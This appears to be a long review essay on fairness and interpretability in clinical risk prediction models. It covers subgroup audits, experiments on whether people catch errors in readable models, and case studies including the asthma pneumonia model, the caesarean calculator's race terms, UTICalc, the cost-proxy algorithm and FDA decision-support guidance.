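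Afrose and colleagues report much larger improvements over separate models for each group, including a gain of 0.33 in AUC for Hispanic respondents. Small samples are unlikely to explain that gain. The training data had around 3,700 Hispanic respondents with the outcome and only 33 predictors, so a regression fitted only to Hispanic respondents should have ranked them nearly as well as a pooled one. A fault in how the separate models were fitted or scored is more likely.

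Overall accuracy was almost the same for every method. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.885, a decision tree had 0.882, and FAIR-PLR had between 0.881 and 0.886, depending on how the researchers defined the groups. According to the abstract, FAIR-PLR matches or improves on every baseline overall, but when the groups were defined by race, its AUC was 0.004 lower than that of ordinary regression, a statistically significant difference. That loss may be worth accepting for a narrower racial gap.

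The bigger drawback is that the model becomes harder to read. With seven racial categories, 33 predictors and an intercept, it has at least 238 coefficients. A clinician can still look up how strongly depression predicts suicidal thoughts in one group, but can't realistically check the whole table by eye. A researcher with a clinical reason to expect one or two differences could add only those interactions and keep the table short.

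### Audits on the same patients

Few published models come with the figures needed to compare groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a 2025 review by Rountree and Lin, examined 45 high-impact articles, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none evaluated a fairness metric. About a quarter of the cardiovascular articles and a tenth of the COVID-19 articles fitted separate models for men and women, which gives each sex its own coefficients, but none did this for race. Of the cardiovascular articles with data on race or ethnicity, 92% had a study population that was more than half one group. In such a model, a coefficient shared by all groups mostly reflects the majority group. The review's search took place in November 2023, so reporting may have improved since.

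Evidence on whether a more flexible model changes the gaps therefore comes from a few dedicated audits. The clearest comparison is in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which predicted who would stop taking opioid addiction medication early. The table gives the lowest subgroup's rate divided by the highest subgroup's, before any mitigation, so values nearer 1 are fairer.

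| Model | Sensitivity ratio | False positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.697 | 0.544 |
| Random forest | 0.708 | 0.530 |
| Boosted trees | 0.707 | 0.529 |
| Neural network | 0.672 | 0.501 |

All four models had large gaps of nearly the same size. Logistic regression was slightly fairer than the tree methods on false positives and slightly less fair on sensitivity. The neural network had the lowest ratios, but they varied much more between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 compared with about 0.005 for logistic regression.

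In another audit, a neural network was the fairest of four models by a test that ignores whether predictions are correct. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes this study by Lucas and colleagues of readmission among 112,077 patients after colorectal cancer surgery. AUC and both error rates differed significantly between racial groups under logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and the neural network. The test was the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which compares how often two groups receive the favorable prediction. All four models passed when black patients were compared with white patients, and failed only for a mixed "Other" category with under 6% of the patients.

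Flexible learners also had fairness problems in audits of suicide prediction. Afrose and colleagues cite a study by Coley and colleagues in which both logistic regression and random forests performed substantially worse for black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients than for other groups. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* reports acceptable equalized odds differences between demographic groups for most models of suicide death, but the exceptions included a random forest and a neural network.

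Simulated audits are less informative about model choice because their designers decide which model is right. *KAISEN* compares logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, but all its patients are synthetic and its formal tests cover only the boosted trees. The boosted trees had an average equalized odds gap of 0.51 between insurance groups even though insurance was not a predictor, so a flexible model does not remove gaps by itself. But the formula that generates the outcomes uses the same clinical coefficients for everyone, so the benchmark cannot show whether flexibility helps when effects differ between groups.

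In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, logistic regression had a wider gap between the rates at which it flagged women and men than a random forest did. The regression flagged 39% of women and 22% of men as likely to be readmitted, while the forest flagged 42% and 35%. Among patients who needed intervention, the regression found 71% of the women and 45% of the men. But the simulated outcomes came from a linear logistic formula, and the regression was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.80 against the forest's 0.74. The forest may have flagged the sexes at more similar rates partly because it was worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients.

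*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine, in American income data. It measured unequal treatment by how well a second model could tell people apart by group from the explanations of their predictions. Unequal treatment was lowest for decision trees with one or two levels, rose as the trees became more complex, and then levelled off. A tree with one split uses a single variable, so its explanations reveal little about group membership, but its predictions could still be wrong more often for one group.

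Many audits are too small to detect moderate gaps, let alone differences between two models' gaps. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the outcome, and its precision is limited by the group with the fewest. *KAISEN* estimates the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting as

2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

where n is the number of cases in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed reference rate. Its smallest racial group had about nine cases, so only gaps above 0.60 were reliably detectable. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant in any of the 16 simulated diseases, but the detection limit was 0.33, so this does not show that the model treated age groups equally. Taking the largest difference among many small groups also exaggerates the gap, since chance alone makes some group look bad.

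Current evidence suggests that flexible models mostly have group gaps about as large as those of logistic regression. No audit on real patients found logistic regression consistently the least fair, and the neural network was the fairest model in one audit and the least fair in another. This is plausible because much of a gap comes from sources common to all these methods, such as outcome rates that differ between groups and predictors that carry information about group. Boosted trees, like logistic regression, minimize the average loss over all patients, so a small group has little influence on either model. The training data may matter more than the choice of model. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, found that adding suitable training data improved subgroup performance more than recalibration did in every comparison with boosted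 trees.

A flexible model is most likely to help a group when predictors relate to the outcome differently in that group and the group has enough patients for the model to learn the difference. Researchers can test for this by fitting each kind of model without the group variable, with it, and separately for each group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses this design with boosted trees. If a separate regression predicts clearly better for the small group than the shared one does, the shared coefficients are the problem, and adding a few interaction terms may be enough to fix it.

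## Experiments on whether people catch errors in readable models

Refitting a regression for one group of patients can show that the shared coefficients fit that group poorly. Many researchers who favor logistic regression expect people to find such faults just by looking at the model. Experimenters have measured the three abilities this expectation combines: predicting the model's output, relying on it more when it is right than when it is wrong, and noticing a specific fault. They have found that seeing a model's workings can help people predict its output without helping them notice its mistakes.

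### Visible coefficients and apartment prices

The most direct test used linear regression. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, on 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with a model's help. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model had either two predictors or eight. Nearly all the predicted prices were the same in every version, so differences in behavior came from the presentation.

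In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's prediction most accurately, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the least accurate, even compared with people who saw none.

Better guesses did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to adopt its predicted price. But people who saw the two-predictor model with its coefficients strayed as far from its predictions as people who saw the eight-predictor model without them. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model but did not follow it more closely.

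To test whether people notice a model's errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People corrected the price less when they could see the coefficients. The table shows how much less, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

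| Experiment | People compared | Shortfall in correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices a tenth as high | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. A shortfall of 0.35 means that, in a random pair with one person from each condition, the person who could not see the coefficients would have corrected the price more about 60% of the time. Still, the effect is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. The results were less consistent for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

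Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. This is plausible for eight coefficients but less so for two, and nobody in the fourth experiment saw more than two. The coefficients may instead have made the price look justified by showing that three bathrooms add $1,050,000. The warning supports the distraction account, but not conclusively. It eliminated the shortfall for the apartment in the table, but for a second, even stranger apartment it reduced the shortfall only from 0.35 to 0.16, a change that chance could explain.

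The third experiment suggests a simple precaution, having people commit to their own estimate before they see the model. This needs a randomized test, because the evidence for it comes from comparing separate experiments. Clinicians may be harder to mislead than the laypeople in these experiments. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which laypeople who saw explanations were more prone to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians were more resilient.

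### Predicting the output of a logistic regression

In a linear model of apartment prices, an extra bathroom adds the same amount to every price, but in a logistic model, how much a coefficient changes a patient's risk depends on the patient's starting risk. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can work out that change from the coefficients.

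In one experiment, 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase saw the coefficients of two-predictor models, along with a starting risk and a change in one predictor. Most could say whether the risk would rise or fall, which required only the signs of the coefficients. When asked whether it would change by about 5, 10, 20 or 30 percentage points, they most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. The participants did not know that the model was logistic, so a clinician with the formula and a calculator would do better. The result applies more to someone who glances at a coefficient table and tries to judge whether a weight is too large.

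Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, so that each coefficient adds a fixed number of percentage points. The share of correct answers about size was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with this version (95% interval). But the straight line turns every risk below about 7% into zero, so it is useless for outcomes as rare as the COVID-19 deaths that Wolfrath and colleagues modelled.

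People can calculate a logistic risk if they have a worksheet. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people work through logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks by hand, then say how the answer would change if one input changed slightly. For the logistic regressions, participants followed a worksheet to multiply each input by its coefficient, add the results and enter the total into a formula. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and people did better with regressions and trees than with neural networks, even though the networks had only three hidden units. This supports the claim that a clinician can verify a printed risk score, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians understand the score, because a person can follow the worksheet without knowing what any input means. Slack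 and colleagues call such tasks a lower bound that a model must pass to count as interpretable.

### Clinicians who received wrong predictions

The largest of these experiments with clinicians used image models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see explanations too. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage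 points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations showed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw them recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations could therefore have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced accuracy further.

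*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy to argue that explanations can be counterproductive. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so the trial is evidence that they failed to fix the problem, not that they caused it. The explanations tested were highlighted regions of an image, which do not show how much a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. A large positive coefficient for age over 80 in a logistic regression would show this, and clinicians might question it more readily.

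In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) tested a model closer to a readable baseline, a logistic regression that uses routine clinical and blood data to predict whether immunotherapy will control a patient's lung cancer. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each judged ten patients, first without the model and then with its predictions and SHAP plots of each predictor's contribution. The physicians' accuracy rose from 57% to 65% (P = 0.04), and their sensitivity from 72% to 87%.

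This improvement is less impressive than it looks. The treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so predicting success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The published figures imply that the physicians recognized about 29% of the treatment failures before they saw the model and about 24% afterwards.

The physicians adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions. Specialists adopted its incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, 72.2%, while the other physicians adopted 63.6% of them. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Because every physician saw the prediction and the plots together, the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. It also does not show whether odds ratios, a nomogram or a point score would have made the wrong suggestions easier to spot.

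*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, not its explanation. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well. The last increase was not significant. The type of explanation may matter, though. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of individual features than with comparisons to typical cases.

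### More trust without better judgment

Explanations can improve average performance by making people follow advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. If the advice were right 80% of the time, these changes would produce 3.3 more correct decisions per 100, even though participants had become no better at recognizing bad advice. With a less accurate model, the same increase in compliance could do harm.

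Surveys of trust cannot replace tests that include wrong predictions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts deterioration in hospital. All three raised participants' stated trust in the model and their stated understanding of it. But an expert had confirmed that all five patients in the study looked high-risk, as the model predicted, so the study does not show whether clinicians would have trusted the model less if it had been wrong.

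Clinicians' reported trust may also differ from their behavior. Most participants in the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were nurses. On average, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations, but they accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures concern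 advice in general rather than readable models, but they show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence readers. A coefficient table would have to counteract that influence in the few minutes a clinician has for each patient.

### Reviewing a model before anyone uses it

A reviewer who inspects a model before a hospital adopts it has more time and does not have a particular prediction to accept or reject. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) consider this kind of review the better use of a transparent model, because clinicians often lack the time to verify each explanation, while experts can examine the whole model once.

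In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. They note that the weakness would have been harder to find in a black-box model. Showing participants the same coefficients made them less likely to correct the error. Unlike the researchers, participants were trying to estimate a price rather than find where the model would fail.

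Hegselmann and colleagues trained an additive model to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care, then asked twelve doctors in Münster, Germany, to review eight of its 68 graphs. A team that included doctors had chosen four graphs that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

The twelve doctors judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They then decided which graphs to keep in the model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha would have been 1 if all twelve had rejected exactly the four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge.

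The doctors could therefore read the model but did not agree on what was wrong with it. Hegselmann and colleagues, who had expected low agreement, think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most of the graphs and would have treated the output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. Two hospitals that each relied on a single reviewer could end up with very different models. Written criteria for rejecting a term, or a discussion among reviewers, might reduce this problem, but the doctors in the study worked alone.

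Making the additive model small enough to review also lowered its AUC, from 0.872 with all 714 predictors to 0.850 with the 34 in the version the doctors reviewed. A logistic regression with 34 predictors had an AUC of only 0.794, so the additive model's curves improved AUC more than the extra predictors did. The graphs also helped the researchers find 157 implausible measurements in the data, the kind of error that Rudin expects readable models to expose.

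Technical reviewers can misread a model too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. A model with few predictors is easier to read correctly, but *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) warns that leaving predictors out can hide bias in the data. This could happen if the LASSO dropped race but kept a correlated predictor such as insurance status.

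None of these studies measured how many serious faults a reviewer finds in a logistic regression. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists looked for surprising patterns in an additive model and edited its curves, but the researchers relied on a usability survey and interviews. A more direct test would be to plant errors, such as a reversed sign or a wrong unit, in several coefficient tables and count how many of the errors clinicians and statisticians find.

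### Validation instead of reading

Some writers conclude that hospitals should care more about whether a model works than whether people can read it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, and that they should likewise judge predictive models by their accuracy and reliability. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients, and they recommended rigorous validation as a more direct safeguard. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* likewise favors verification over explanation.

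Jabbour and colleagues' trial supports this position. Most clinicians would struggle to recognize an age-related bias from a few highlighted X-rays, but a researcher who compared the model's accuracy in older and younger patients would probably detect it. Reviewers can also compare the error rate from validation with a standard they set in advance, whereas the doctors in Münster had no such standard for judging a graph.

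Validation compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and the records may contain the same bias as the model. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups need admission, but doctors admit 50% of group A and only 35% of group B. A model that predicts an average risk of 35% for group B will look well calibrated in new samples from that hospital, while one that correctly predicts 50% will appear to overestimate risk by 15 percentage points. The pneumonia model in which asthma seemed protective had a similar problem, and *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) credits the model's readability with allowing researchers to find the error.

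Validation can also miss a fault that affects rare cases. A model can have an excellent AUC and still fail on an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and blood results missing from the validation sample. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent their three-bathroom apartment because no apartment in their data suited the test. Someone who reads the coefficients can likewise invent a patient with an unusual combination and calculate the predicted risk.

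Reading the model would not settle the question about group B, though, because a coefficient does not show why the group's admission rate is lower. Validation at another hospital would help only if doctors there made different decisions. To find out, researchers need an outcome that does not depend on the admission decision. For example, they could check whether patients sent home from group B later died or needed emergency care more often than those sent home from group A.

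## Clinical equations whose coefficients were questioned

Researchers and clinicians have changed several published equations because they objected to one coefficient in each. Advocates of readable models most often cite the pneumonia model in which asthma seemed protective, but the full details of that case support their argument less clearly than short accounts of it do.

### Asthma in the pneumonia models

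In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The researchers wanted high-risk patients admitted and the others treated at home, and they hoped to test this in a clinical trial. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC 0.09 higher than logistic regression's on one dataset and about 0.02 higher on another.

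The project also tried a rule learner, a program that produces readable if-then statements. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low recorded risk, they would no longer get that care.

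The researchers assumed that neural networks fitted to the same records contained the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they rejected the networks and used logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell what other patterns needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

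The logistic regression had the same fault, a negative coefficient for asthma, but a researcher could overwrite the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coefficient was −0.4 and that a patient without asthma had a predicted risk of 12%. An otherwise identical patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 8.4%. Setting the coefficient to zero would raise that risk to 12%, and setting it to 0.4 would raise the risk to 17%. Clinicians have to choose the value from other knowledge, because the data include too few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment to determine which value is right.

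Overwriting the asthma coefficient is safer than deleting the variable and refitting the model. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are presumably more common among asthmatics. In a refitted model, these variables would take on some of asthma's negative weight, so the model would still underestimate asthmatics' risk. The same would happen in a retrained neural network, but there would be no coefficient table to show it.

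The case is therefore good evidence that readable models are easier to correct, but weaker evidence that people find faults by reading coefficients. Caruana and colleagues credit the discovery to the rule learner, not to the logistic regression, although the same information was in its coefficient table. This may be because the asthma rule was a sentence that any doctor would find odd, while the asthma coefficient was one row in a long table. The table was long partly because medical experts had split every continuous variable into ranges, including ten for age.

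Two similar faults went unnoticed for about twenty years, until Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the data. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to reduce the risk of death, probably because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's logistic regression probably had negative coefficients for both conditions. If so, the project's researchers missed both faults even though they could read the coefficients and knew what kind of error to look for.

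### Race and ethnicity in the caesarean calculator

Nobody had to discover the race terms in the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean, because its developers had published them. A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth. A successful attempt spares her an operation, but a failed one ends in a caesarean during labour, which is riskier than a planned one. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a Nomogram for Prediction of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, used data on 7,660 women to estimate the chance of success. Their logistic regression was

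log odds = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body mass index − 0.671 (if African American) − 0.680 (if Hispanic) + 0.888 (if any previous vaginal birth) + 1.003 (if a vaginal birth since the caesarean) − 0.632 (if the reason for the caesarean may recur)

The table applies this formula to a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 28 who has never given birth vaginally.

| Patient | Predicted chance of vaginal birth |
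|---|---|
| Neither African American nor Hispanic | 71% |
| African American | 56% |
| Hispanic | 56% |
| Neither, but the reason for the caesarean may recur | 57% |
| Neither, but aged 47 | 56% |

Being African American lowered the estimate as much as being 17 years older or having a body mass index 11 points higher, and slightly more than a recurring obstetric problem, such as labour that stopped progressing. According to guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, women with at least a 60% to 70% chance of success have no more complications from attempting labour than from a planned caesarean. In this example, one woman is above that range and the other is below it, so the difference in their estimates could affect their care.

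Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) criticized the calculator in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a survey of race terms in clinical equations. They argued that its lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women could steer them towards surgery, although women of color in the United States already had more caesareans than white women. They also pointed out that the calculator omitted marital status and type of insurance, which had been associated with success in the original research. This is a strong objection to the choice of predictors, because if all three reflect social circumstances, a statistical association alone does not justify including only race.

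The argument for keeping the terms is that Black and Hispanic women in the data had lower success rates. Dropping a group indicator can make a group's average predictions wrong, so a woman told that her chance is 71% might attempt a labour that she would have declined at 56%. The strength of this argument depends on why the rates differ, which the coefficient for Black women, −0.671, does not show. Vaginal birth depends partly on how long an obstetrician lets labour continue. If obstetricians operate sooner on Black women, the coefficient measures their behaviour and the calculator helps perpetuate it. But if the cause is an unmeasured medical condition, removing the term withholds useful information.

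Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues published a replacement equation in *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in term gestations* (2021). It uses age, height, weight, obstetric history, the reason for the earlier caesarean and treatment for chronic high blood pressure, but neither race nor ethnicity. They developed it from 11,687 births in the same research network's caesarean registry, 74% of which were vaginal. Its AUC was 0.75 (0.74 to 0.77), the same to two decimal places as the original's. The comparison is approximate because the two groups of women were not identical, but the race terms evidently added little to the ranking of women by their chance of vaginal birth. The equal AUC does not show whether the new estimates are too high for some groups.

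Publishing the formula let critics calculate and dispute how much a woman's estimate depended on her race, without needing patient records. The developers could respond with a revised model whose performance was open to the same scrutiny.

### UTICalc before and after the race term

The developers of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in feverish young children, revised it in stages, and *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes the versions. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have such an infection. Children this young cannot provide a urine sample on demand, so a doctor who wants one quickly has to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable.

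The first, from 2018, was a logistic regression with five yes-or-no predictors: age under 12 months, being a girl or an uncircumcised boy, being Black, a temperature above 39°C, and no other source of fever. It recommended a catheter at a predicted risk of 2% or more, which gave a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of 35%. The predictors have only 32 possible combinations, so all the model's predictions fit on one page, and anyone can find the children whose recommendation would change if their recorded race changed.

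The developers found that removing race narrowed the gap in sensitivity and hardly affected the number of infections diagnosed, but in the 2020 version they kept race in the formula and added an alert for children whose race had decided the recommendation. In 2022 they removed race and added two predictors, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours. Sensitivity was then about 96%, and specificity was still about 35%.

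The difference in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 44 percentage points in the first version to 14 in the 2022 version. Some of this improvement may come from the two new predictors. The estimates are very uncertain, with standard deviations of 34 and 19 points, because they come from repeated samples of only 100 children.

The recommendations changed for 77 of the 292 children in the test data (26%), but the share recommended for a catheter fell only from 59% to 56%.

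| Change from the 2018 version to the 2022 version | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers built a decision tree for two choices, whether to insert a catheter and whether to give antibiotics. They assigned each possible result a utility between 0 and 1, then averaged these, weighted by probability, to get an expected utility. This was 0.950 with both versions. The difference in expected utility between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the researchers judged this change non-significant (P = 0.44). They concluded that the revision had made predictions fairer but not outcomes.

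The distinction between fairness in a model's performance and fairness in patients' health is sound, and *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) also makes it. But the evidence that the two diverged for UTICalc is weak, because the utilities come from estimated medical bills and leave out pain, kidney damage and anything else the children experienced. A visit costs $900 without a catheter and $1,323.67 with one. An untreated infection costs $1,804 because the child has to return.

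The researchers then squared each bill's distance from $1,117.50 so that larger bills would count disproportionately. But the $900 visit is $217.50 from that figure and the visit with a catheter is only $206.17 away, so a healthy child scores slightly better after an unnecessary catheterization than after going home without one. The measure therefore cannot reflect the benefit of sparing children the procedure.

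The reported P-values are also hard to reconcile with the published estimates. The sensitivity gap improved by 0.297, with a standard deviation of 0.149. An estimate two standard deviations from zero would normally give a P-value near 0.05, but the reported value is below 0.0001. The utility gap changed by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally give a P-value near 0.002, but the reported value is 0.44. By the usual calculation, the evidence for a change in outcomes would be stronger than the evidence for a change in the sensitivity gap. The analysis does show that a quarter of the children received different advice, but it is unknown whether their health would have differed.

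### Cost in place of illness

Critics of the caesarean calculator and UTICalc could point to a term for race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that had no such term. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. It used a year of insurance data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

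At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A correct prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care. To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

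If the algorithm had been a published regression, heart failure, diabetes and high past spending would all have had positive coefficients, as doctors would expect, and there would have been no race coefficient to question. Each coefficient could have been an accurate estimate of how its variable related to cost. A reader could have found the fault only by asking why a programme for sick patients was predicting expenditure.

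### Why proxies and biased labels are hard to see

A label is the recorded outcome that a model is fitted to predict. Hoche and colleagues define label bias as a label, or a stand-in for one, that works well for some patients but not for others. The simplest form is under-recording. If doctors record only a fraction r of a group's true cases, and never record a case that is not there, then

recorded risk = r × true risk

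If a group has the same risk as other patients but only a fraction r of its cases are recorded, the log odds of a recorded case change by about log(r) for everyone in the group when the outcome is rare. If r is 0.7, a logistic regression with an indicator for the group gives it a coefficient of about −0.36, an odds ratio of 0.70. A reader can see this coefficient and question it, but it would be the same if all cases were recorded and the group really had 30% fewer of them.

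Without the indicator, part of the error moves to whichever predictors differ between the groups. In an invented population with two equal groups, everyone's true risk is 5%, but doctors record only 3.5% in group B. One district is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The recorded risk is then 3.8% inside the district and 4.7% outside it, so a regression with district as its only predictor gives living there an odds ratio of 0.80. A reader might wrongly conclude that living in the district lowers risk.

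Dropping the sensitive variable removes the coefficient that a critic could have questioned but leaves some of the bias in the coefficient of a proxy that looks harmless. A reviewer with data on group membership can check for proxies by testing how well the remaining predictors identify the group. But a strong link to the group is not itself a fault, since a predictor such as blood pressure may both differ between groups and affect the disease.

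The model that Hoche and colleagues use as a case study has a label problem unrelated to race. It warns of circulatory failure in intensive care, using data from a Swiss hospital. Nobody had recorded circulatory failure directly, so the developers defined it by high blood lactate and a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. This definition is unreliable for neurological patients, who often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up. The developers noticed this by examining the definition and knowing how neurologists treat patients, without needing to inspect the fitted model. They could not check for ethnic differences because the data did not include ethnicity.

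Validation against the same records does not reveal under-recording, because cases that doctors never recorded do not count as missed. Label problems are easiest to find with a second measure of the same need. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the algorithm's scores with chronic conditions because they had medical records as well as costs. A comparable check for the caesarean calculator would compare how long obstetricians let labour continue in women of different races whose labours are progressing similarly.

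### FDA guidance on reviewable software

American regulators' test for whether software is a medical device includes whether a clinician can review its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, which exempts it from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device requirements. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. It was issued in final form in January 2026 and revises a 2022 version.

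One criterion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations". The aim is to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

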